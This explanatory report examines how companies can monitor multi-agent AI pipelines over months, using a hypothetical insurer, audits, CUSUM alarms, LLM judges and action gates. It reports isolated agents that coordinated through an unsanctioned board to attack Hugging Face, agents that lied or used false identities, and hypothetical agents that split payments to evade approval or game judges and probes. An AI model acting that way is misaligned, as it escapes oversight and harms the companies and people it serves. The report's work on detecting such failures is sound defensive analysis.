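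Success in a friendly office is also weak evidence of how an agent will cope with people who want to break it. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where people quickly manipulated the agent, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Some of the insurer's customers would have money to gain from doing the same.

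### A shop and a café with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs legally employs. Each of Andon's later businesses uses a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and customer messages, according to Fortune (2026).

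Within two weeks, Luna had made mistakes in staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. At Andon's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The staff put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

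These errors cost little and were easy to see, partly because people had to handle the goods. A less visible decision may matter more to companies. Mona couldn't get BankID, a digital identity that many Swedish services require and that belongs to an individual person, so it chose an electricity supplier partly because that supplier didn't ask for one. This choice was reasonable, but an agent could treat a safety control as the same kind of obstacle. For instance, the insurer's payment agent might split a 7,400-dollar payment in two to avoid waiting for approval.

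The shops show that newer agents can do far more than Claudius could in its first month, but not yet that they can run a business profitably over the long term. A full year of accounts from Andon Market, including the cost of the time staff spend correcting mistakes, would be much better evidence of long-term profitability than simulated profits on Vending-Bench 2 or the 77-hour trial of 15 real businesses.

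### Larger groups

In June 2026, 239 people in a temporary Californian community each got a personal agent for four weeks. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes agents that worked through a messaging app and could search the community's calendar or sign their owners up for events. The agents also looked for people their owners might like to meet. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese article on the experiment, reports that the agents suggested 572 introductions and both sides accepted 147 of them, about a quarter.

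The agents also wrote 469 forum posts and drafted a charter for themselves. Some invented details in personal introductions, and one account used several identities. People made the final decision on every meeting, which limited the harm such errors could do. The experiment doesn't show how many accepted introductions were based on false information.

Far larger networks exist, but they are harder to learn from. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 days of a social network for AI agents, with about 176,000 posting agents, 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments. There were fewer than half as many comments as posts, so at least half of the posts received none. The agents therefore interacted less than one might expect from their number. The archive also records what the agents wrote, but not what their owners had told them to do.

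In the most serious case, a test spread to the outside world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

That behaviour developed within days, so the incident supports the premise about interaction much more than the one about drift. It also shows that monthly reviews can be too infrequent.

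### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best measurement of a slow effect comes from software much simpler than a language model. Programs that set petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines whether they weakened competition. No public list showed which stations used the programs, so the economists had to infer it from the prices.

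They looked for structural breaks, dates on which a station's way of setting prices changed abruptly and stayed changed. For example, a station that has changed its price about four times a day for two years and suddenly starts changing it ten times a day has probably installed the software. Most of the breaks came around the time the programs became widely available, which supports this interpretation.

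Comparing stations with and without the software could still mislead, because stations may have bought it when they expected business to improve, in which case margins would have risen anyway. The economists therefore used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. A headquarters that buys software for the whole brand is less likely to be reacting to conditions at one station.

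In their 2020 working paper, Assad and the other economists found that adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average at stations with competitors nearby, but had no such effect at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be a little over 2 cents. Harrington (2024) notes that the published version extends the pattern to places with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted it.

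The rise also took about a year to appear after both stations had adopted the programs. The economists suggest that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. A trial at only one station would have missed the effect, as would a three-month trial at both. Of all the cases from live use, this one most clearly supports the claim that short tests of single systems can miss what happens later.

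The study doesn't show exactly what happened inside the programs. The station owners may have changed the settings as they gained experience. Rivals may also have bought from the same supplier, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the concern that a shared supplier can help its customers to coordinate. The economists inferred which stations had adopted the programs, so they will have misclassified some. Language-model agents might learn faster or slower, or might refuse to collude, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in simulation. The result is a reason to look for slow effects between agents, but it can't be used to estimate how large those effects are.

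### Most company agents have short leashes

Unlike most company agents, the Village's agents have open-ended goals. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is based on a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed systems, and 20 interviews with teams behind such systems. In 68% of cases the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The teams made their agents reliable more through the design of the whole system than through better models or algorithms.

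This is a strong reason not to expect the Village's troubles in ordinary companies. Errors compound far less over ten steps than over 1,000, and an agent that stops so soon has little time to pursue a mistake like the imaginary mailing list, which went on for four days. Reid and colleagues also found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, which supports the same conclusion.

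More recent figures show that the use of agents has spread but give less detail on how companies limit it. *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web* (Zinner, 2026) cites a KPMG survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which 53% of US companies with revenues of at least $1 billion had deployed agents. The survey's definition was so broad that it could include an ordinary workflow feature that a vendor had renamed. The figures on step limits date from 2025. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so companies have more reason to relax those limits.

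However, limiting the steps in each job doesn't prevent effects that build up slowly over many jobs. Each price change by the petrol programs was also a short job, and the insurer's notes file would keep growing even if every claim took fewer than ten steps.

### What companies don't publish

No large company appears to have published a full record of how a multi-agent system performed over many months. Such a record would give the number of jobs, the failures and how people found them, every change of model or instructions, and how often staff had to intervene. DBS, for example, has described the size and design of its credit-memo system, but not how its error rate has changed from month to month.

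In August 2026 Zinner searched for operations in which an agent had a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left a record that outsiders could inspect. Only a handful qualified, including Andon Market, the AI Village and Ultrathink. Ultrathink is an online shop with ten agents, and it publishes a weekly note that includes one incident. Zinner's own newsletter, which an agent helps to run, had disclosed mistakes from its first days, such as uploading its production database to a code repository and mistaking a login page for a list of popular software. The agent is also a co-author of the article about the search.

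A few small firms write about their experience in more detail. *Memex(RL) and the Memory We Already Run* (2026) draws on a year in which one human and several long-lived AI roles worked together at a calligraphy business. A year is long enough to be relevant, but the business chooses what to report about itself, and the human was closely involved, so the case is a poor guide to a system that mostly runs alone.

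Large firms have understandable reasons not to discuss their deployments publicly. Zinner points out that a company that automates claims processing gains little by publishing its failures, and that contracts may forbid it. Systems that work well also tend to become unremarkable, so the public record may miss many successes as well as failures.

Vendors have strong reasons to publish successes. Suppose 100 companies try a system and it works well for 30 of them. If 20 of those 30 agree to appear in a case study, and only one of the other 70 describes its failure in public, then 20 of the 21 published accounts are favourable. A reader would see a success rate of 95% when the true rate was 30%, even if every account was accurate. Long deployments make this bias worse, because a case study from the third month stays online even if the company abandons the system in the ninth.

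Public incidents alone don't fill the gap. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. That investigation would explain one failure but wouldn't show how many similar systems had run safely. The insurer would need that number to estimate its own risk, and can currently get it only by keeping its own records.

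## Monitoring: what to record and how to detect change

The insurer has to keep records from the first day to learn how often its own pipeline fails. In June it can't find out what an agent read in January unless it saved the text. It can decide what to save by considering what people will ask after a bad payment.

### From questions to records

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent know when it acted? | The full text each agent received at each step, including tool results, as well as what it wrote |
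| Where did this piece of information come from? | The author, time and source of every handoff, note and change to a shared file |
| What changed before the errors began? | The versions of the model, instructions, tools and harness in use at each step |
| Did the agent have permission? | The permission it used and the approval, if any, behind it |
| Did a person step in? | Every override or correction, with the reason |
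| Was the result right? | Reversed payments, complaints, reopened claims and audit results |

A log of what the agents wrote doesn't show what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures from an earlier collection that contained only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of them. If a payment agent pays without mentioning the approval limit, it may have ignored the limit or never received it, and only its input shows which. After compaction, the insurer needs both the summary and the text it replaced.

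Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own permanent ID and naming a person who is accountable for that copy. If ten copies of the payment agent share one login, nobody can tell from the finance software which one made a payment. They also recommend marking shared files with their author and the evidence behind them. In the AI Village, such a mark would have shown the searching agents that Claude had made the mailing-list file itself.

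What happens after a payment is good evidence of whether it was right, but this evidence arrives late and is one-sided. A customer will probably complain about receiving 1,800 dollars too little but may keep quiet about receiving 1,800 dollars too much. An insurer that counted only complaints could conclude that its agents pay too little when they actually pay too much.

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. If four agents take ten steps each per claim, with 10,000 tokens of context per step, six months of claims come to about 36 billion tokens, or roughly 150 gigabytes of text. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the log brings together medical and bank details from every claim. The insurer can keep those details in a separate, protected store and put only references to them in the log.

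### One claim in the record

Here is a shortened trace of a claim for a repair at Northside Motors, the garage that the agents treat as exempt from sending photographs. The garage's invoice is for $2,400.

| Time | Who acted | What they received | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 10:02 | Intake agent | Claim form; scan of the invoice; note 1172, "Northside Motors is exempt from photographs" | Recorded a repair cost of 4,200 dollars; asked for no photographs |
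| 10:03 | Assessment agent | The intake record; the customer's policy | Proposed paying 4,200 dollars |
| 10:05 | Fraud-check agent | The intake record; the proposal; note 1172 | Marked the claim clear |
| 10:06 | Payment agent | The proposal; the fraud-check result; version 12 of the payment rules | Paid 4,200 dollars under its own permission |
| 27 June | Accounts clerk | An email from the garage | Recovered 1,800 dollars; gave the reason as "invoice misread" |

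The full trace would also give each agent's ID and the versions of its model, instructions and tools.

A reviewer who had only the outputs would see four agents agreeing on 4,200 dollars. The trace includes the scan, so the reviewer can see that the intake agent received the right figure and copied it wrongly. The history of note 1172 shows a separate problem, that the assessment agent wrote the note in April without a source. The insurer can then find and recheck every claim in which an agent received that note, including those nobody has complained about.

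### Three ways to miss the cause

Reid and colleagues describe three reasons why an investigation may not find the cause of a failure. The record may be incomplete, for instance if the insurer didn't save the scan. It may be complete but so long that the decisive step is hard to pick out. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

Better record-keeping can deal with missing records, but it seems less likely to solve the problem of steps that are hard to identify, because one complete trace can support several explanations (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

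Harm could build up in the claims pipeline without a decisive step. If the assessment agent judged fair prices from recent invoices and the fraud-check agent compared each claim with recent ones, garages could raise their prices a little every month without any single invoice looking unusual. After a year, the insurer might be paying 10% more per repair. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) handles such cases by estimating how much each earlier action added to the risk.

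Joint causes can also be common in very small systems. *AUDITA* (2026) reports a test in which one agent solved maths problems and another combined the answers. The agents shared responsibility for 138 of 145 bad outcomes. However, the experimenters planted the faults, and their definition of responsibility took account of each agent's duties. Fewer outcomes might count as joint under a definition that ignored duties.

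### How often software finds the right step

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the decisive error in each, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labeling took about 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

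The automated method that was best at identifying the right agent gave a language model the whole log at once, and it was correct in 53.5% of cases. A method that went through the log step by step was best at finding the decisive step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the decisive step fell to nearly zero.

Better records and better methods have both helped since then. Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures with the agents' full inputs, and compared attribution with and without those inputs. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) had a model check at individual handoffs whether the receiving agent had used the information faithfully, and then use those findings to choose the decisive step.

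| Test | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 220 | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and reruns | 220 | 67% | 33% |
| Guo and colleagues, average of five test sets | 1,228 | 66.8% | 57.6% |

Three of the five test sets in the last row contain planted errors, which seem to be easier to find, so the large improvement it shows may be overstated. On the two sets of natural failures, the method found the right step in 31% and 54% of cases, compared with 57% to 81% on the planted ones. The same model averaged 52% when it read the whole trace, so the handoff checks added less than six points. Newer general-purpose models don't solve the problem on their own. *ReCast* (2026) reports that three models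 from 2026, reading step by step, picked the right step in only 11% to 32% of cases.

Some of the apparent errors are disagreements about which mistake counts as decisive. For the Northside claim, Zhang and colleagues' rule would blame the intake agent, which made the earliest mistake. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it didn't. They would blame the fraud-check agent if it was instructed to compare the record with the invoice.

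*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts independently marked faulty steps in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. The researchers argue that tests with one right answer therefore make models look worse than they are. When they asked models the same question several times, the answers covered many of the experts' differing views.

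The insurer can test the software's answer by replaying the Northside claim from the assessment step, using a copy of the finance software. It could run the claim 50 times with the correct 2,400 dollars in the record and 50 times with the misread 4,200. If the pipeline pays the right sum in 49 of the corrected runs and in none of the others, the misreading explains the bad payment.

Attribution is also more reliable across many failures than for a single one. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent in one system made decisive errors most often. That may be enough to choose which agent to improve first, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping a person responsible for any causal finding with serious consequences.

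### Baselines and probe tasks

Attribution starts after someone notices a failure. To notice a gradual change, the insurer needs a baseline, a record of how the pipeline behaves when it works acceptably. The baseline could include the error rate in audited claims, the number of steps per claim and how often the fraud-check agent questions a proposal.

Probe tasks give the cleanest comparison with the baseline because the work stays the same. The insurer reruns sample claims every month with a copy of its notes, and those claims can serve as probes if it knows the right answers. It should delete the copy after each run. Otherwise the invented claims would enter the live notes, and by the third month the agents might find the answers there.

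Using the same probes each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the pipeline gets 190 of 200 right in January and 180 in June. If these were two separate samples of claims, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But because the probes are the same, the insurer can see which results changed. If 12 went from right to wrong and only two from wrong to right, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

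Probes lose value as the work changes. A new policy wording can change the right answer to an old probe, and probes from January won't include a type of battery damage that first appears in April. Engineers may adjust the agents' instructions until the agents pass the probes, which can raise scores more than it improves the handling of real claims. The insurer can add new probes every few months, keep the old ones for comparison and hide some probes from the engineers. Even then, agents that recognise a probe as a test may handle it differently from real work.

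The baseline can also go out of date. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this in a simulation with five agents that asked one another questions and stored the answers. Forty of the 50 questions had fixed answers, and the answers to the other ten changed over time. The monitor asked every agent the questions at regular intervals and measured how much the group's answers had changed.

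When the monitor used a fixed baseline from early in the run, it repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents learned new answers. Using a rolling baseline of the last 200 steps avoided most of these. With the rolling baseline, the monitor also caught an agent that, within ten steps, began to answer with a planted phrase up to 75% of the time. But when the same change took 800 steps, the monitor mostly missed it because the baseline shifted along with the agent's answers.

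Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. But their monitor measured how much the answers changed, not whether they were right. The other agents' accuracy fell during the slow change, so counting the right answers to the fixed questions might have revealed it. The insurer could use a moving baseline to catch sudden breaks and still compare each month's probe score with January's.

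Replacing a model can make a monitoring baseline useless. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a statistical monitor on normal runs of one small model and then applied it to another model doing the same tasks. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and barely distinguished failures from successes. After recalibration on the new model, it scored a failed run higher than a healthy one about 89% of the time. Monitoring is therefore least reliable just after a model update, when a company most needs to detect changes.

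Each agent may also need its own alarm threshold. In the simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), the experimenters deliberately shifted an agent's behaviour. A badly calibrated threshold of 0.126 produced only a mild warning, while the corrected threshold of about 0.052 produced the strongest warning.

### Random audits and a running sum

Probes cover only the kinds of claims that someone thought to include, so experienced claims handlers also need to check a random sample of real claims. Claims that customers dispute or that software flags are more likely than average to have been handled wrongly, so checking only those would overstate the error rate.

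Suppose the handlers audit 200 of the 3,500 claims that the pipeline processes each week, and the error rate rises from 1% to 2%. They will find about four errors a week instead of two. That is easy to overlook, because even at the old rate they would find four or more in about one week in seven.

A CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, combines weak evidence over several weeks. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. After each audited claim, the insurer updates a score:

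$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P(x_t \mid 2\%)}{P(x_t \mid 1\%)}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the result of audit number $t$, and the fraction is the probability of that result at a 2% error rate divided by its probability at 1%. An error is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the score. A correct claim adds $\ln(0.98/0.99)$, about −0.01, so it takes about 68 correct claims to cancel one error. The score keeps falling back to zero at a 1% error rate, where there are about 99 correct claims per error, but climbs at 2%, where there are about 49.

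The insurer raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring language models in the same way, with a threshold chosen to control false alarms. If the insurer accepts one false alarm a year, or one per 10,400 audited claims, the threshold is about 3.3. The alarm then comes an average of about 680 audited claims, or three and a half weeks, after the error rate doubles. By then the pipeline will have mishandled about 120 more claims than it would have at the old rate.

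| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after errors double |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at six or more errors in one week | 62 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 3.3 | 52 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 9.2 | More than 400 years | 11 weeks |

The threshold in the last row, $\ln 10{,}400$, is far stricter than the insurer needs and triples the delay. It requires no further calculation, because a general theorem guarantees that it keeps false alarms below one a year. Auditing more is a more useful way to shorten the delay. With 400 audits a week, the insurer would detect the change in about two weeks, still with one false alarm a year.

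These figures assume that errors occur independently and that the handlers recognise every one. One bad note can cause a burst of errors, which would set off the alarm sooner. If the handlers miss half of all errors, the alarm will come later, because they will see the rate rise only from 0.5% to 1%.

Random audits are also poor at finding rare but serious events. If ten claims a day exceed 5,000 dollars, a weekly sample of 200 will contain only about four of them. If compaction caused the payment agent to make two large payments a day without approval, a weekly sample would contain, on average, less than one of these payments. A short program that compares every large payment with the approval records would find the fault on the same day.

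Dubey's results support using such fixed checks wherever possible. On tasks where software could recompute the total, a program checked that the agent's total matched the tool results and that the agent had made every required call. It caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. But a fixed check can't determine whether a settlement is fair, so the insurer still needs a person or a language model to read the settlements.

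### When most alarms are false

An LLM judge, a language model that grades or flags other agents' behaviour, can read every trace. Suppose 0.5% of traces are bad, and the judge catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.05} \approx 8\%$$

Out of 3,500 traces a week, the judge would flag about 190, and only about 16 of those would be bad. It gets few traces wrong, but good traces outnumber bad ones 199 to 1. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about 0.45% of good traces.

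Real judges may do worse than this one. Dubey found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged about 5% of healthy cases. If 0.5% of traces were bad, only about 5% of such a judge's alarms would be correct. In Emergence World, checks against the records confirmed just under half of the judge's deception flags.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of drift. If bad traces doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the first judge's flag rate would rise only from 5.4% to about 5.9%. A slight increase in the share of good traces it flags could have the same effect. To tell these causes apart, the insurer would need to audit a random sample of both flagged and unflagged traces.

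A second judge can remove many false alarms if its errors are independent of the first judge's. If it has the same error rates as the first and reads only the traces the first flagged, 62% of the alarms it confirms will be correct. But if both judges misread the same kinds of documents, so that the second confirms half of the first one's false alarms, only 14% will be correct.

### Judges with the agents' blind spots

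Like a second assessment agent, a judge can make the same mistakes as the agents it checks. If it reads a blurred 2 as a 4, as the intake agent did, it will approve the record. Reid and colleagues also warn that if developers train or adjust agents to get a judge's approval, the agents can exploit the judge's weaknesses. Its approval rate would then rise even if the work got no better.

Combining checks that fail in different ways can catch problems that a single check misses. Dubey's judge caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which bad data had entered the agent's context. The statistical monitor caught all of the bad-data cases on the same set of tasks. For the insurer, comparing each payment with the garage's own electronic invoice would be a check more independent of the agents than having another language model read the same scan.

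Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors to measure how many a review process catches. The insurer could test its judge this way every week, but the result would probably overstate the share of natural errors the judge catches. Guo and colleagues' method was much better at locating planted errors than natural ones, and the same may be true of judges.

### Changes in how agents affect one another

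A group of agents can change even if each agent's messages still look normal. Reid and colleagues recommend building a graph of how information moves between agents. The insurer could draw one from its logs each week, with an arrow from every agent to each agent that used its output. A new arrow from the payment agent back to the intake agent would mean that errors can now travel in a loop. If 40% of fraud checks relied on one note, the insurer would have reason to check that note separately.

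The rate of disagreement is also worth tracking. If the fraud-check agent questioned 6% of proposals in January but 1% in June, and audits found as much fraud as before, the agent might have started to conform. However, the graph includes only the channels that the insurer records. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unsanctioned message board, which a graph of approved handoffs would have left out.

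*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) proposes two more general measures of the links between messages. *Closure* measures whether each stage receives what the previous stage returned, allowing for any intended change such as a summary. The insurer could check this by logging each handoff both as sent and as received.

Their other measure, *contribution*, asks how much a reply affects what comes next:

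$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{H(S' \mid S, A)}{H(S' \mid S)}$$

where $S$ is the message an agent receives, $A$ is its reply, $S'$ is the next message it receives, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose that someone who knows only $S$ would consider four next messages equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If knowing the reply narrows them to two, 1 bit remains and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If the fraud-check agent's warnings stopped having any effect on the other agents, $\varepsilon$ would fall towards zero, even if the warnings themselves were as good as ever.

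Hafez and colleagues applied the measures to 2,171 dialogues between people, 58 between a person and a model, and eight between models. In the dialogues that involved models, replacing each reply with one from another turn typically cut the measured contribution by 87% to 92%, so the measure responds to which reply belongs to which message. But it gave a clear result for both sides in only 24 of the 58 conversations between a person and a model, and all 58 came from one author. Closure held automatically in these logs because each message appeared only once. None of the dialogues contained a labelled fault, and the researchers say they have not validated a detector. The measures are worth recording as an experiment, but the insurer shouldn't rely on them for alarms yet.

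### Monitoring at the scale of an AI company

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives figures for monitoring its own internal use of agents. For common coding tools, a Claude model reads the input and output of 25% of the tool calls that could have a significant effect. The share is 0.2% for other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% for the rest. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 records a week. An earlier Anthropic risk report also lists security monitoring and checks on pull requests (proposed code changes).

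Sampling like this is much better at detecting repeated behavior than single events. If an agent does something harmful once, a 25% sample has a 75% chance of missing it. If the agent does it ten times, the sample has a 94% chance of including at least one case. With a 0.02% sample, it would have to happen about 15,000 times for the chance to reach 95%. According to the report, monitoring also doesn't cover all use of agents, and there are simple ways to disable it.

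A company that saves its records can search them again once it knows what to look for. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a retrospective search for cases in which models had reached the open internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, less than 2% of the 481 million but still far too many for people to read. Anthropic therefore used its own models, along with tools that examine a model's internal workings, to establish what had happened.

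A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biological content did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging.

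Those filters checked conversations with people, but the same thing could happen to a monitor of agents. A week without alarms looks the same whether the pipeline is healthy or the monitor is off. The insurer could send the monitor one known-bad trace every day and treat it as a fault if no alarm follows.

### Failures that monitoring finds too late

An alarm's usefulness depends on how much harm occurs before it. A delay of three and a half weeks may be acceptable for small overpayments, because the insurer can trace and recover many of them. It is far too long for failures that develop within days, like the attack on Hugging Face. For those, the insurer would need automatic limits on unusual activity, such as a cap on payments per hour.

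Monitoring can miss very slow changes for a different reason. At the German petrol stations, a judge that read one price change at a time would probably have found nothing wrong, and a moving baseline would have adjusted to the higher prices. The economists could see the effect because they compared these stations with others that didn't use the software. The insurer could keep a similar comparison group by having people handle a random 2% of claims from start to finish. If the agents' average payment rose by 10% over a year and the people's didn't, the insurer would see the difference even though no single trace looked bad.

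That comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake that the people also make. If the handlers, the auditors and the agents all misunderstand the same clause in a policy, the probes will have the wrong answers and the auditors will confirm them. The insurer might not learn of the mistake until a court or regulator disagrees with their reading of the clause.

A running sum gives no warning of a failure that happens once in 90,000 claims, because no trend precedes it. Some actions do all their harm at once, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending a large payment to an account that the recipient empties within minutes. A monitor that reads the trace afterwards can help explain what happened, but preventing the harm requires software that checks the action before it runs and can block it.

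## Trustworthiness: what would justify relying on the system next month

Suppose the insurer has run its pipeline from January to June with careful records and few bad payments. It must now decide whether to let the agents keep paying claims in July and whether to give them more work. The comfort most managers will feel with both choices after six quiet months isn't evidence of how the agents will perform in July.

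### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness depends on evidence, while trust, as Reid and colleagues define it, is a stance one party takes towards another. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the person who approves large payments checks each one carefully in January and rejects 3% of them. By June this person expects the agents to be right, glances at each payment and rejects 0.5%. The manager sees fewer rejections and trusts the agents more, although the evidence about them is weaker because nobody is checking the payments properly.

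Even a good record covers only claims that the pipeline has already paid, so the insurer needs several further premises to justify a forecast for July.

### The argument from a good record

Suppose auditors checked 200 random claims a week for 26 weeks, or 5,200 in all, and found 52 errors, a rate of 1%. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The auditors recognised nearly all the errors in the claims they checked.
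2. They checked enough claims to estimate the error rate as precisely as the decision requires.
3. In July the pipeline will have the same models, instructions, tools and permissions, and new notes won't have changed how it behaves.
4. July's claims will resemble the earlier ones in number and kind, and so will the people and systems that the pipeline deals with.
5. An error in July will cost about as much as errors have cost so far.
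6. Therefore the pipeline will get about 1% of July's claims wrong, at about the same cost per error.

If the premises hold, the insurer can expect about 150 errors among July's 15,000 claims, probably between 100 and 200, and can budget for them. The same audit supports a much weaker forecast about disasters. Even if the auditors found no payment to a criminal's account, the rule of three still allows nearly nine such payments a month.

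The insurer can strengthen premises 1 and 2 by auditing more claims and auditing them better. Premises 3 to 5 are about July, so even a perfect record of the past can't establish them. Four common changes break them:

| Change | Premise it breaks | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, either in an agent or for writing its summaries | 3 | Probe claims, handoffs, and a run long enough to trigger compaction |
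| A new partner agent, such as one that sends a garage's invoices | 4 | The joined system, with the partner's agent or a stand-in |
| Wider permissions, such as a payment limit of 20,000 dollars | 3 and 5 | Proposals in the new range, while a person still decides |
| More volume, such as 1,500 claims a day instead of 500 | 4 | The pipeline and its reviewers at full load |

Retesting after a model change can take weeks. Suppose the insurer sends 5% of its claims, or 25 a day, to a pipeline with the new model and audits all of them. It needs about 900 audited claims to have a good chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 1% one. Collecting that many takes about five weeks. If the vendor replaces its models every few months, the insurer will spend much of its time relying on a version with a short record. It can shorten the wait by running old claims with known answers through the new version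 first.

More claims can cause problems even if the error rate stays at 1%. With 1,500 claims a day, the insurer would have about 450 errors a month instead of 150. The notes file would grow three times as fast, and 30 large payments a day would wait for approval instead of 10.

Some changes happen gradually, so there is no single date that would prompt a retest. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it competes for scarce places with dozens of agents that have adapted their strategies. Even if the agent itself hasn't changed, the old test no longer reflects the conditions it works in. A company therefore needs to retest at regular intervals as well as after known changes.

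Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility of judging an agent like an apprentice, by accumulating evidence over time instead of relying on a single assessment before launch. They point out that an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held accountable for its actions. The comparison is also weak because an apprentice who has done well for six months will still be the same person the next month, while a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight.

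A good record can't rule out such changes, so companies also need controls that still work when the forecast is wrong. Emergence AI emphasizes, above all, software that blocks forbidden actions. Gradient Institute, where Reid and colleagues work, starts with the question of who governs the agents. A third approach expands what agents are allowed to do in stages, under human review.

### Gates that block forbidden actions

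Satya Nitta, the chief executive of Emergence AI, told Mishra in a Verdict interview that language models alone are not enough to control autonomous systems. Nitta thinks they need surrounding software that constrains their actions "provably and with mathematical certainty".

Such software checks an agent's requests before the agent's tools carry them out. A hard payment limit in the finance software would be one example. Engineers can test the check with sample requests, but formal verification can prove that it blocks every request that breaks the rule. This is feasible because the proof covers a small piece of ordinary software and not the language model.

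The main advantage of a gate is that it doesn't rely on the assumption that an agent with a good record will keep behaving well. The gate still limits what the agent can do after a model update, after compaction has deleted the rule from the agent's context, and after another agent has described the approval as a formality.

Akkil and colleagues argue for gates using a theorem by Wolf and others, which shows that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt of limited length can trigger it. Training alone therefore can't guarantee that a model will never do something. But the theorem is about prompts that an adversary chooses, so it doesn't show that months of ordinary claims would lead a payment agent to break its limit.

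A gate stops only the acts that someone has defined. If the payment agent split a $7,400 payment in two, the gate would let both halves through. The engineers can change the rule to cover the total paid on each claim, but an agent that opened a second claim for the same accident would get past that rule too. A misread invoice is harder still to catch, because the wrong payment satisfies every rule about amounts and the proof remains correct. The agents in Emergence World's Claude town lied in ordinary messages, which a gate on theft and arson would have let through.

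Gates can also limit the total harm from permitted actions. The limit on single payments would still allow 500 payments of 5,000 dollars in one day, or 2.5 million dollars in total. If the insurer normally pays 600,000 dollars a day, a daily cap of 900,000 dollars would prevent most of that loss. The cap would also delay valid claims after a hailstorm, so someone has to be available to raise it.

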